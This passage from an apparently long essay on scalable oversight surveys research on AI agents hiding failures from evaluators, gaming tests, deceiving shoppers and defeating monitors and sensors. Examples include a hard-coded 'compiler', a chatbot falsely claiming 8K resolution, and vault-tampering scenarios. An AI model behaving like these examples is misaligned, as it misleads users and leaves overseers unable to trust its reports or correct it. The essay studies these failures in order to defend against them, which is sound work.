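| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs openly | Stops after the drivers (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Default installation (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Uses the long log | Default installation (optimal) |

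Modelling the partial view produced the optimal policy in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF produced it in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because under their theory ambiguity remained in that setting. They also gave the training method the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Real evaluators differ from one another, and none has a belief about every event inside a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features they care about.

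*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler approach for cases where missing information is the evaluator's only limitation. The developer trains the reward model on only what the evaluator saw, instead of the full record. This stops the reward model from linking the evaluator's ratings to events the evaluator didn't know about. In theory, it might then generalise correctly to full records.

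### Inspecting a random sample in full

The other approach is to let the evaluator see more. Inspecting every task in full may be impractical, but a developer can inspect a random sample and penalize any concealment it finds. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, an idea he traces to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

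Suppose that hiding a failure gains the agent g points if nobody notices. Inspectors catch it with probability q, and the agent then loses the gain and pays a penalty P. Hiding is unprofitable on average if

q · P > (1 − q) · g.

At a detection rate of 1%, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain from hiding a failure. With CUDA and a suspicion of 50%, a hidden failure scores −2 and an open one −4, so hiding gains 2 points and the penalty must exceed 198 points. If the inspectors recognise only half of the hidden failures they examine, the detection rate falls to 0.5% and the penalty must exceed 398 points.

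The developer could instead train only on the inspected tasks. A hidden failure would then get its true value of −5, which is worse than −4, so it would need no extra penalty. But the developer would have only one score for every 100 tasks. For the company whose network agent proposes 4,000 changes a day, a 1% sample would still require 40 full inspections daily.

Inspection fails altogether when there is no record to find, for instance because an intruder erased the logs. The detection rate is then zero, and no penalty is large enough to make up for that.

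Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. Saunders assumes that the agent correctly predicts how the penalty affects its reward, but an agent that learns only from experience may never encounter the penalty. If it hides failures in one task out of 1,000 and inspectors check 1% of tasks, it incurs the penalty once in 100,000 tasks on average, and training reinforces the hiding in the meantime.

Large penalties can distort honest work as well. Saunders imagines an AI that writes critical essays under a supervisor who checks them for plagiarism against a random selection of library books. So many books discuss Shakespeare that the AI might repeat one by accident, so it may write about an obscure blog post instead. It also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. The developer may not know the detection rate. Saunders suggests using a low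 estimate, which keeps the deterrent strong enough but makes the penalties larger than necessary.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to raise the detection rate instead. One AI model, the monitor, reads the full record of each task and accuses the agent of deception or clears it. Another model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim against the record. The monitor earns points for accusations that the record supports, and the agent loses points for them. As with random inspection, the expected penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. The method still works if the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as correct verdicts earn the monitor more than incorrect ones.

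Li and colleagues report that this method reduced deception in a role-playing task 26.0% more effectively than the best alternative they tested. In a shopping task, their agents were up to 39.8% better at succeeding without deception. The improvement persisted when the monitor was less capable than the agent. These agents were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are only modest evidence about the strongest systems. The method also requires a full record that the monitor can interpret.

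### Passing tests and usable software

Software is a good place to measure how much a partial view misleads evaluators, because automated tests check a few of a program's behaviours and a reviewer can then examine the whole program.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) provides the closest parallel to the CUDA example. It studied agents that set up software projects. When a project lacked a component it needed, some agents fabricated a replacement. Telling them not to do this reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small.

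METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a fuller review. METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its attempts passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none was ready to use as it stood, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time people took to do the tasks from scratch.

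The agent could not see the tests in advance, and METR excluded attempts that had found the original human solution online. So the gap shows only that the tests left out much of what maintainers want, not that the agent was gaming them. The reviewers were METR's own staff, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four actual maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for the reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

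Some of those rejections were over style, and others were because the change broke other code or did not solve the problem. The AI models could not revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually can. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and test results have risen quickly since then. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. METR found some signs that approval by maintainers rises more slowly than test results, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

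Unlike the two METR studies, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent works directly towards the tests used to judge it. Agents were given 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. The written instructions called for everything in the hidden tests.

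Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap between the two pass rates never exceeded 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some that needed more than 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the right answers to the visible tests.

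Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an agent may sincerely try to build a working database and fail to make its parts work together. But either way, a team that sees only the visible tests would overrate the program, especially on the large projects it has the least time to review.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable agents often got lower true reward. The results may differ because a stronger programmer can more easily build what the tests were meant to check. More attempts did not reliably reduce the gap. With one agent, Codex, the gap was largest when the search kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, as we would expect from the winner's curse, but another agent showed the opposite pattern.

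An agent's working notes sometimes show how it fitted a program to the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent repairing Carbon, a date library. The agent noted that the tests set the default conversion factors and required calendar arithmetic, and it wrote a branch of the code for that configuration. The repair might also work with other settings, but the visible tests could not show whether it did.

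A natural remedy is to keep some tests hidden. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests helped very little in detecting cheating on its programming problems, whereas an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. This need not conflict with SpecBench, where the hidden tests measured whether the program worked and checked combinations of features that the visible tests did not cover. An evaluator probably learns little more from hidden tests that resemble the visible ones.

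## Actions the evaluator can see but does not understand

A complete record of an agent's work is of little use to an evaluator who can't understand it. The security team could store every byte that its network agent reads and sends, and still miss that one of today's changes will let an intruder in. Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016 and returned to it in 2019. He calls the solution *informed oversight*, evaluation that uses everything the agent knows about how good its action is.

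### How the agent comes to know more

Christiano's original example was an agent trained to make original art. The evaluator scores the finished picture but cannot tell an original from a copy. Suppose the agent has seen ten million pictures and, in a few seconds, copies one of them with small changes. An evaluator who checks one picture per second may need up to 116 days to find the source. Being a better artist and critic than the agent would hardly help, because the evaluator has to search for the source, while the agent started from it.

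Plagiarised art is a fairly harmless failure, and at least one reader could not see why it mattered. Christiano's later example was an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The evaluator can watch every bit that crosses the network, but the bits mean almost nothing to someone who doesn't know what they do. A harmless-looking sequence can cause a great deal of trouble, so an evaluator who doesn't understand the traffic can miss an attack as easily as one who has no log of it.

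We can set out the argument as four premises.

1. Training makes high-scoring actions more common.
2. The evaluator can score an action only by what they can work out about it.
3. The agent picks up knowledge about the effects of its actions that the evaluator lacks.
4. Some of this knowledge bears on which actions the evaluator overrates.

If all four hold, training rewards the agent for using its extra knowledge against the evaluator's interests. In Christiano's version, someone wants protection from attack and rewards the AI highly whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI then searches for actions that will lead this person to conclude that nothing happened, such as disabling whatever would have revealed the attack. Someone who wants money faces the same danger, because the AI can convince them that they are rich without earning them anything.

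The claim that the agent knows more than the evaluator is the premise most open to doubt, since the evaluator may have more computing power and see all the same inputs. Christiano believes it because training adjusts the agent's parameters over a very large number of examples and keeps whatever reasoning leads to high scores, without anyone writing that reasoning down. A reader suggested that the agent's advantage might be just a kind of memory, and that the evaluator could catch up by consulting the training data. Christiano agreed that access to the data is a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but he saw no guarantee that an evaluator studying the data would find everything the agent had learned from it.

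Informed oversight requires the evaluator to have the facts that the agent has about the consequences of its actions, but not to understand fully how the agent works. Christiano's example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. It saves its user the work of choosing the line by hand, but it probably contains no information the user lacks.

### Rejecting whatever the evaluator does not understand

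A simple response, which a reader proposed to Christiano, is to give a low score to any action whose rationale the evaluator cannot follow. The rule would keep the agent from outperforming its evaluator, but the reader thought this acceptable because developers could later raise the limit by giving the evaluator more capable AI assistants.

Christiano's first answer is that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to find. He thinks this may also be an important part of how people act intelligently. If an AI recommends an unusual design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow, people can either build it to see whether it works or refuse. Always refusing would permanently rule out many useful actions. Better assistants might eventually explain the design, but by then the AI will probably have proposed others that are even harder to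 understand.

An evaluator can be misled if it approves an action it does not understand because the action seems to work. The agent may know something about why the action only appeared to work. People often approve actions this way, and it seems reasonable, but if a team approves a firewall rule because reports of break-ins stopped after similar rules, it will also approve a rule that only stops the reports.

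Christiano's other answer is that any real action has many consequences we understand and many we don't, so we can't sort actions into those we understand and those we don't. The team may know that blocking a range of addresses will stop a certain kind of scan, but have no idea which customers' software will fail next month as a result. If the team has to know all of an action's consequences before approving it, it must reject everything, but if knowing some of them is enough, a harmful action can pass.

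The reader then suggested a more practical test, in which evaluators ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes approve an action with bad side effects, but they would make the same mistakes without an AI. Christiano replied that people who devise a sophisticated plan themselves usually understand why it works, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. The reader gave a good counterexample, which has the same result without involving an AI. Somebody with an imperfect attack detector could try various defences, happen on one that blinds the detector, and then use it everywhere.

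This counterexample shows that the difference is one of degree. Someone who tries ten defences is unlikely to find one that fools the detector, but a training process that tries ten million may well find several. An evaluator who asks "would I approve of this if it were my own idea?" does not account for how many alternatives the process discarded before arriving at this one.

The agent could also explain its proposals, but Christiano saw two difficulties. First, the evaluator sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and an agent optimizing for approval has no incentive to explain that. One possible remedy is to have a second AI argue against the proposal. Second, the agent may know something only because of complicated regularities in its training data, which no short explanation can convey.

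Another participant in the discussion described an agent that pursues a harmful goal by searching for plans that look good to the evaluator when paired with a normal-sounding explanation. The first reader objected that training should remove such an agent, because a similar agent that cared slightly more about looking good would score higher. The objection is right in theory, but reinforcement learning does not reliably find the highest-scoring agent. An agent that cares only about looking good is also no safer if the evaluator's judgement is flawed.

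We can illustrate the loss from the rejection rule with rough numbers. Suppose 95% of the proposals the team cannot follow would each gain the company 30 points, and the other 5% would each lose it 200 points. The agent can distinguish the two groups.

| What the team does with these proposals | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 0 |
| Accepts all of them, before further training | 18.5 |
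| Accepts only those that the agent expects to help | 28.5 |

If the harmful proposals look even slightly better to the team, further training on the team's scores can push the average for a team that accepts every proposal towards −200. A cautious company could reasonably reject them all, but Christiano worries that a less cautious competitor would accept them. He has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem.

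During the exchange, Christiano acknowledged that he had been making two separate points. The first is that rejecting actions the evaluator does not understand makes an agent less useful. The second is that the usual way to recover that usefulness, approving whatever seems to work, can make the agent unsafe. The reader was right that the first point alone does not show any danger. Rejecting such actions remains an option for anyone who can accept the loss in performance and can decide how much understanding is enough.

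### An evaluator that knows whatever the agent knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an evaluator for which the third premise, that the agent knows things the evaluator doesn't, would be false. Roughly, an evaluator has this property, which he calls *ascription universality*, if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation.

To make this precise, we need to say what the evaluator and the computation believe. We can learn the evaluator's beliefs by asking questions and taking the answers at face value, but an arbitrary computation may not answer questions or may answer them dishonestly. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of *ascribing* beliefs to it. For example, we can show a chess program a position, assume that it is trying to win, and infer from its move that it expects a certain line of play to favour black. We can also ask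 how its output would have differed if some fact about the world had been different. An ascription is unreasonable if the knowledge comes from the method of ascription rather than from the computation. For instance, we can't say that a program knows Fermat's Last Theorem just because it answers "yes" to every question.

The next step is to define "better informed". It would be too much to require the evaluator to be more accurate about every quantity. Even someone who learns a new and true fact will almost certainly become less accurate about something. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E_B for the evaluator's and E_A for those we ascribe to the agent. The evaluator's beliefs *dominate* the agent's if

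E[X | Φ(E_B, E_A)] = E[E_B[X] | Φ(E_B, E_A)]

for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Whatever we learn about what each of them believes, our best guess about X is what we expect the evaluator to believe. Suppose our own estimate of the chance of a break-in is 4%. We then learn that the evaluator puts it at 1% and that the agent's behaviour implies 6%. If the evaluator's beliefs dominate, we should now say 1%.

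No single evaluator can dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than it. Ascription universality therefore applies to a family of evaluators, each of which must dominate the one computation assigned to it. Christiano hopes that each evaluator needs to be only slightly more powerful than its computation.

Such an evaluator would solve the informed oversight problem. Let X be the true value V(a) of an action, and let the score S(a) be the evaluator's expectation of it, E_B[V(a)]. Once we know the score, the definition gives

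E[V(a) | S(a) and any simple fact about the agent's beliefs] = S(a).

Oversight is adequate, from our point of view, only if we expect action a to be better than a′ whenever the agent chooses a because it has the higher score. Nothing we could learn about the agent's beliefs should change our minds. The argument assumes that the agent keeps choosing, even in situations unlike those in training, the action that would score higher.

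The definition is hard to satisfy because an evaluator cannot ignore heuristics just because it doesn't understand them. Suppose a computation searches through simple programs for one that labels a set of photographs correctly, then runs that program on a new photograph. We have good reason to trust the result even if we don't know how the program works. The evaluator must therefore understand everything that the program's heuristics imply about the photograph.

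Understanding the program's reasoning looks feasible if the program makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An evaluator with access to the training data can follow the deductions, see that the rules predicted past cases well, and adopt them for that reason. It is harder if the program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, because the evaluator must then find the right way to translate facts about atoms into facts about Alice and Bob.

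Evaluation is hardest when a program gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. Suppose it has been right in all 1,000 cases that the evaluator could check. It would have the same record whether it always tells the truth or does so only when the evaluator can check, so the record doesn't change the odds between these two hypotheses. A reader worried that the odds might be close to even, which would be far too risky for a method that relies on many such judgements. Christiano questioned that figure and replied that answers that are true only when checked become catastrophic only if something is choosing the false ones to cause harm. That is a fair reply for ordinary errors, but past answers cannot rule out a program that is earning trust to exploit later. That requires evidence about what happens inside the program.

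Even an evaluator with ascription universality would not give us a guarantee. The definition depends on whom we trust. We can be wrong about this, and people can disagree, since engineers at Google may trust an evaluator that their users don't. If an agent plans to trick the evaluator, we expect the plan to fail, but someone who selects among enough agents may find one whose plan succeeds. Christiano responds by requiring the evaluator to dominate the whole process, including the selection. For a trained agent, this means the evaluator must have all the information in the training process, including information that no longer appears in the finished agent's beliefs.

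Nobody has built a universal evaluator. Christiano's candidates are large teams of people and AI systems that divide questions among themselves, and debates between AI systems. He doesn't think any of the practical versions are plausibly universal "without some additional mechanisms".

### Asking the AI what it knows

We could try to get the AI to report what it knows, instead of trying to make the evaluator as knowledgeable as the AI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this approach with the example of a diamond in a vault.

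An AI controls the vault's many locks, sensors and other devices. It contains a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the plans are far too complicated for people to follow. One might protect the diamond, while another might replace it with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

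People can see every action in the plan, but some of its results happen off camera, so the example combines a lack of understanding with partial observation. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing several independent sensors is sensible. But they don't want to depend on this, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

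The predictor very likely represents the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations, because it correctly predicted what the camera would show after the camera stopped showing the room. The proposal is to add a *reporter*, a second part of the model that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without knowing how the theft works.

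The developer has to train the reporter on questions that people can answer. A weak AI could operate the vault in simple scenarios, including some with obvious tampering, while people label what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these questions. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan. The table shows how each would answer whether the diamond is in the room.

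| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly carries it off | No | No | Yes |
| Someone steals it and clumsily tapes a photo of it over the lens | No | No | Yes |
| Someone steals it and feeds the camera perfect false footage | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, which the training data cannot include, so training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. Labeling mistakes even favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 examples, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator's correct answers to those 20 are marked wrong. A developer who ends up with the human simulator is no better off, because the AI can still get its plans approved by fooling people.

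Translation may be difficult because the predictor might not describe the world as people do. It might track what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A simple rule connects these two descriptions, but nobody knows how to make training find such a rule in general. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

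Some proposals try to penalise the human simulator, which reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks normal, whatever information the predictor has. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. Suppose a person who watched the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, answering "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. Its answers would respond to the predictor's state but carry no information about whether anyone had tampered with the camera. When simulating a person takes less computation than translating the predictor's state, so does this trick.

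Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. The counterexamples show that these methods can fail, but not how often they would fail in real systems. Progress has been slower than they hoped. In 2021 they expected that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress or clearly understood the difficulty. In a later overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers discusses the related goal of detecting when a model gets good results "for the wrong reasons". He writes that nobody has stated this goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been deprioritised. He does not speak for the whole organisation, and says that many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

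The same overview gives a reason why examining a finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's parameters were scrambled this way, reading them would reveal nothing about hidden knowledge. ARC therefore plans to monitor the model during training and record new structure as it forms.

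### Experiments on getting models to report what they know

Real models seem to contain information that their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work by Mallen and Belrose in which "quirky" models gave wrong answers, but the researchers could recover the right ones using *linear probes*, which are simple formulas that estimate a property from a model's internal activity. It is harder to find the truth without already knowing which answers are true.

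*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests two families of methods for doing this. *Easy-to-hard* methods train on questions that people can answer, in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones, much as in the vault. *Unsupervised* methods use no labels. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a feature of the model's internal activity that gives confident and opposite readings when "yes" and "no" follow the same question. Truth is such a feature, but so is whether a character in the prompt agrees with the answer.

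The researchers suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, and built new ones with three complications.

- **Distracting features.** The model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers altered one solution at random, for instance by adding exclamation marks or by having a character endorse it. Another test used political statements that differed both in accuracy and in political leaning.
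- **Unbalanced examples.** The model had to spot malicious computer commands after the method had trained on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.
- **Questions without a definite answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, and checked whether the method was less confident about the latter.

Every existing method tested did significantly worse with these complications, and none did reliably well on any of the three. On the political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining the two families of methods, or combining several unsupervised predictors, helped only partly. These failures resemble the human simulator problem, since a method that detects what a character in the prompt believes could also detect what the evaluator believes. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with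 8 and 70 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. A stronger model may represent truth more clearly, but probably people's beliefs as well.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was. After training, they told it that its evaluator was more reliable than any in training, hoping it would answer accordingly.

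In the main test of this, a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting one earned s points, where s measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model saw a label that described it. At the end, the label described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement. The results are averages over nine training runs.

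| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The nine runs behind these averages differed widely. Six learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three continued to agree with users much as the original model did. In a second test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers and then told it that the evaluator was unbiased. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels undid less than half of the drop.

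The paper presents these experiments as a proof of concept, and they differ substantially from the vault case. Whenever s was below 1, honesty already earned more reward than agreement, so the model had practised with evaluators who preferred the truth. Everyone involved could also do the task, which was adding one-digit numbers. In the vault case, the developer would have to describe an evaluator who detects every trick and hope that the model understood the description as intended.

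*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed about an event from a large number of their responses, and compared this with their answer when asked once for the event's probability. For the best models, the single answer gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses. Weak models' stated probabilities were much less informative. So when the most capable models are asked what they believe, their answers largely match the beliefs that guide their other responses. But inferring beliefs from responses would miss any knowledge that didn't affect those responses, and a model that consistently answered as a human simulator would also look consistent.

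All these experiments used questions for which the researchers could find the answers, or at least knew what they wanted the model to do. This is hard to avoid, because nobody can score a method on questions that nobody can answer. A method that succeeded in these experiments would therefore still be untested on questions that nobody can check, which is where the two reporters in the vault give different answers.

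### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, an evaluator can sometimes rely on a result without understanding how the AI reached it. Suppose an AI model writes several hundred papers, each with a purported proof of a new and difficult theorem. The full arguments are on the page, but few people could judge them, and specialists would need a very long time to referee so many papers carefully.

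Suppose some of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A computer program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If the checker works correctly, an evaluator who gives 1 point to a proof that passes and 0 to one that fails will be right about whether the proof shows that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, however strange the proof is and however hard the model searched for it. Rejecting everything people don't understand would needlessly discard these results. The evaluator also doesn't need to rely on the model's past record, because the program checks every step of the new proof.

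When a proof checker scores a model's proofs, the score tracks whether the formal statement is true, and people still have to check that this statement means what the paper claims. Suppose a paper says that every object of a certain kind has some property, but a mistake in the formal definition means that no object can satisfy it. The formal theorem is then trivially true because there are no such objects, and the checker will accept its proof. A model that earns points for accepted proofs has some incentive to make mistakes like this. But a definition is usually far shorter than a proof, so people have much less to understand. They must also judge whether the theorem is interesting.

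The papers without formal proofs could contain errors that no program has checked for. For those papers, the evaluator still has to read an argument that the model may understand better than they do. A model that has learned to write convincing proofs may write some with mistakes that are hard to find, whether or not it can detect them itself.

The network team could use the same approach for narrow claims. A program can prove that no message from outside can reach the payroll server under a given set of firewall rules, and the team can trust this without following the agent's reasoning. But the team mainly wants to know whether the company will be better off in three years with this change than without it, and nobody has stated that question formally so that a machine can check it.

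## Judgements that the AI's own output can distort

Much of what the security team knows about a configuration change comes from the agent that proposed it. In describing the change, the agent can stress some effects, leave out others and sound more or less confident, and these choices affect the prediction the team bases its score on.

We can add the description to the formula for the score. If the agent describes action a with message m, the score becomes

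S(a, m) = Σ p(o | a, m) · u(o).

The true value V(a) doesn't change with the message, as long as the company carries out the same action. Suppose a break-in counts as a loss of 1,000 points. A rule that really lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by one percentage point scores 10 points more than a useless rule. A message that persuades the team that the useless rule would do the same also adds 10 points. The AI can therefore gain as much by raising the team's hopes as by improving the result, and raising hopes may be much easier.

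The team can't solve this by ignoring what the agent writes, because an honest explanation improves the prediction. The team could correct for exaggeration if it knew exactly how the agent chose its words, but training keeps changing how the agent does this, just as it changes how often an agent hides failures in a log.

### Foresight and hindsight feedback

RLHF usually relies on *foresight feedback*, which evaluators give before they know a response's results. They rate the response as soon as they have read it, so the rating rests on a prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing this with *hindsight feedback*, which evaluators give after seeing real or simulated results.

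To define the two precisely, let z be a person's state of mind after talking to the AI, and let s be the state of the world. U(s, z) is the value of what follows when a person with that state of mind acts in that world. Both kinds of value are averages of U, but over different beliefs about the world:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the person's own belief b(s | z)
hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a simulator's belief w(s).

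The state of mind z appears in both because what people believe affects what they do next, such as which television they buy. Only the foresight value also uses z to predict how well the purchase will turn out, and that prediction lets the AI earn reward by influencing z.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) is a training method in which the AI gives advice and a real or simulated user makes a decision. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next, then simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that result. Simulation avoids the delay of waiting for real outcomes and the harm that bad advice could do to real people. Real outcomes also carry their own risks as a training signal.

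### An adviser in an online shop

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping chatbot. A customer chooses between three products and has one absolute requirement. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features, with some features left unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask.

In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one. Two had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but the table did not list its resolution. The true utility of a purchase that meets the requirement is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the $1,438 television scores 1 and the $1,860 one about 0.77. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution,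 and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

The same thing happened on average. In one set of runs with the model Llama-2-7B, training on immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. A purchase can't score below −1, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. Training with hindsight produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. The researchers found the same pattern when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

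The effects also reached beyond shopping, though the training used only shopping conversations. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked more closely at the chatbot's language in the same kind of shop. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, a 48% increase, and also made the chatbot use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

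The feedback that trained the RLHS chatbots came entirely from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer, judged which of two shops gave better service, and simulated the results. Liang and colleagues checked this judge against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants each. It agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in nine tries.

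### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots, each with 100 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

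| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the chatbots, and might have picked the worse one because it scored 0.05 points higher. The immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Making the advice more truthful therefore also made customers' first impressions more informative.

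The study is strong evidence about this shop but much weaker evidence about slow consequences. Liang and colleagues describe the second rating as a measure of long-term satisfaction, but participants typically finished the study in under five minutes. They also shopped to requirements set by the researchers and did not receive a television, and the trained models had written the chatbots' answers in advance. Most importantly, a table gave a definite answer to whether a product met the requirement.

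Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches perfect feedback as the evaluator sees more of what follows. If the evaluator sees N steps into the future, the part they miss can change the comparison between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible difference in value within one step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. This shrinks quickly when the distant future counts for little. But if each month counts only 1% less than the month before, seeing the first year still leaves room for about 89% of the largest possible difference. For the security team, a simulation of one year would settle rather little about a change whose main effects come later.

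### What the simulator must not read

Hindsight feedback helps only if the simulated result does not depend directly on the AI's claims. If the simulator reads the whole conversation, including the false statement that the $1,010 television has 8K resolution, it may describe a customer enjoying an 8K picture, and the false statement earns a high rating again. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the advice can affect the result only through what the customer decides to do.

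Liang and colleagues argue that, with this separation, the AI gains nothing by distorting the simulator's predictions, even if some of them are wrong. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

The argument is right about one kind of incentive, but another remains. Suppose the simulator wrongly assumes that every television of a certain brand has 8K resolution. The chatbot can't change this error, but it can exploit it by getting more customers to buy that brand, if necessary by lying to them about the alternatives. The simulated customers would then rate the purchase highly, even though real customers would regret it. This is another case of the winner's curse, with the simulator's errors in place of the evaluator's.

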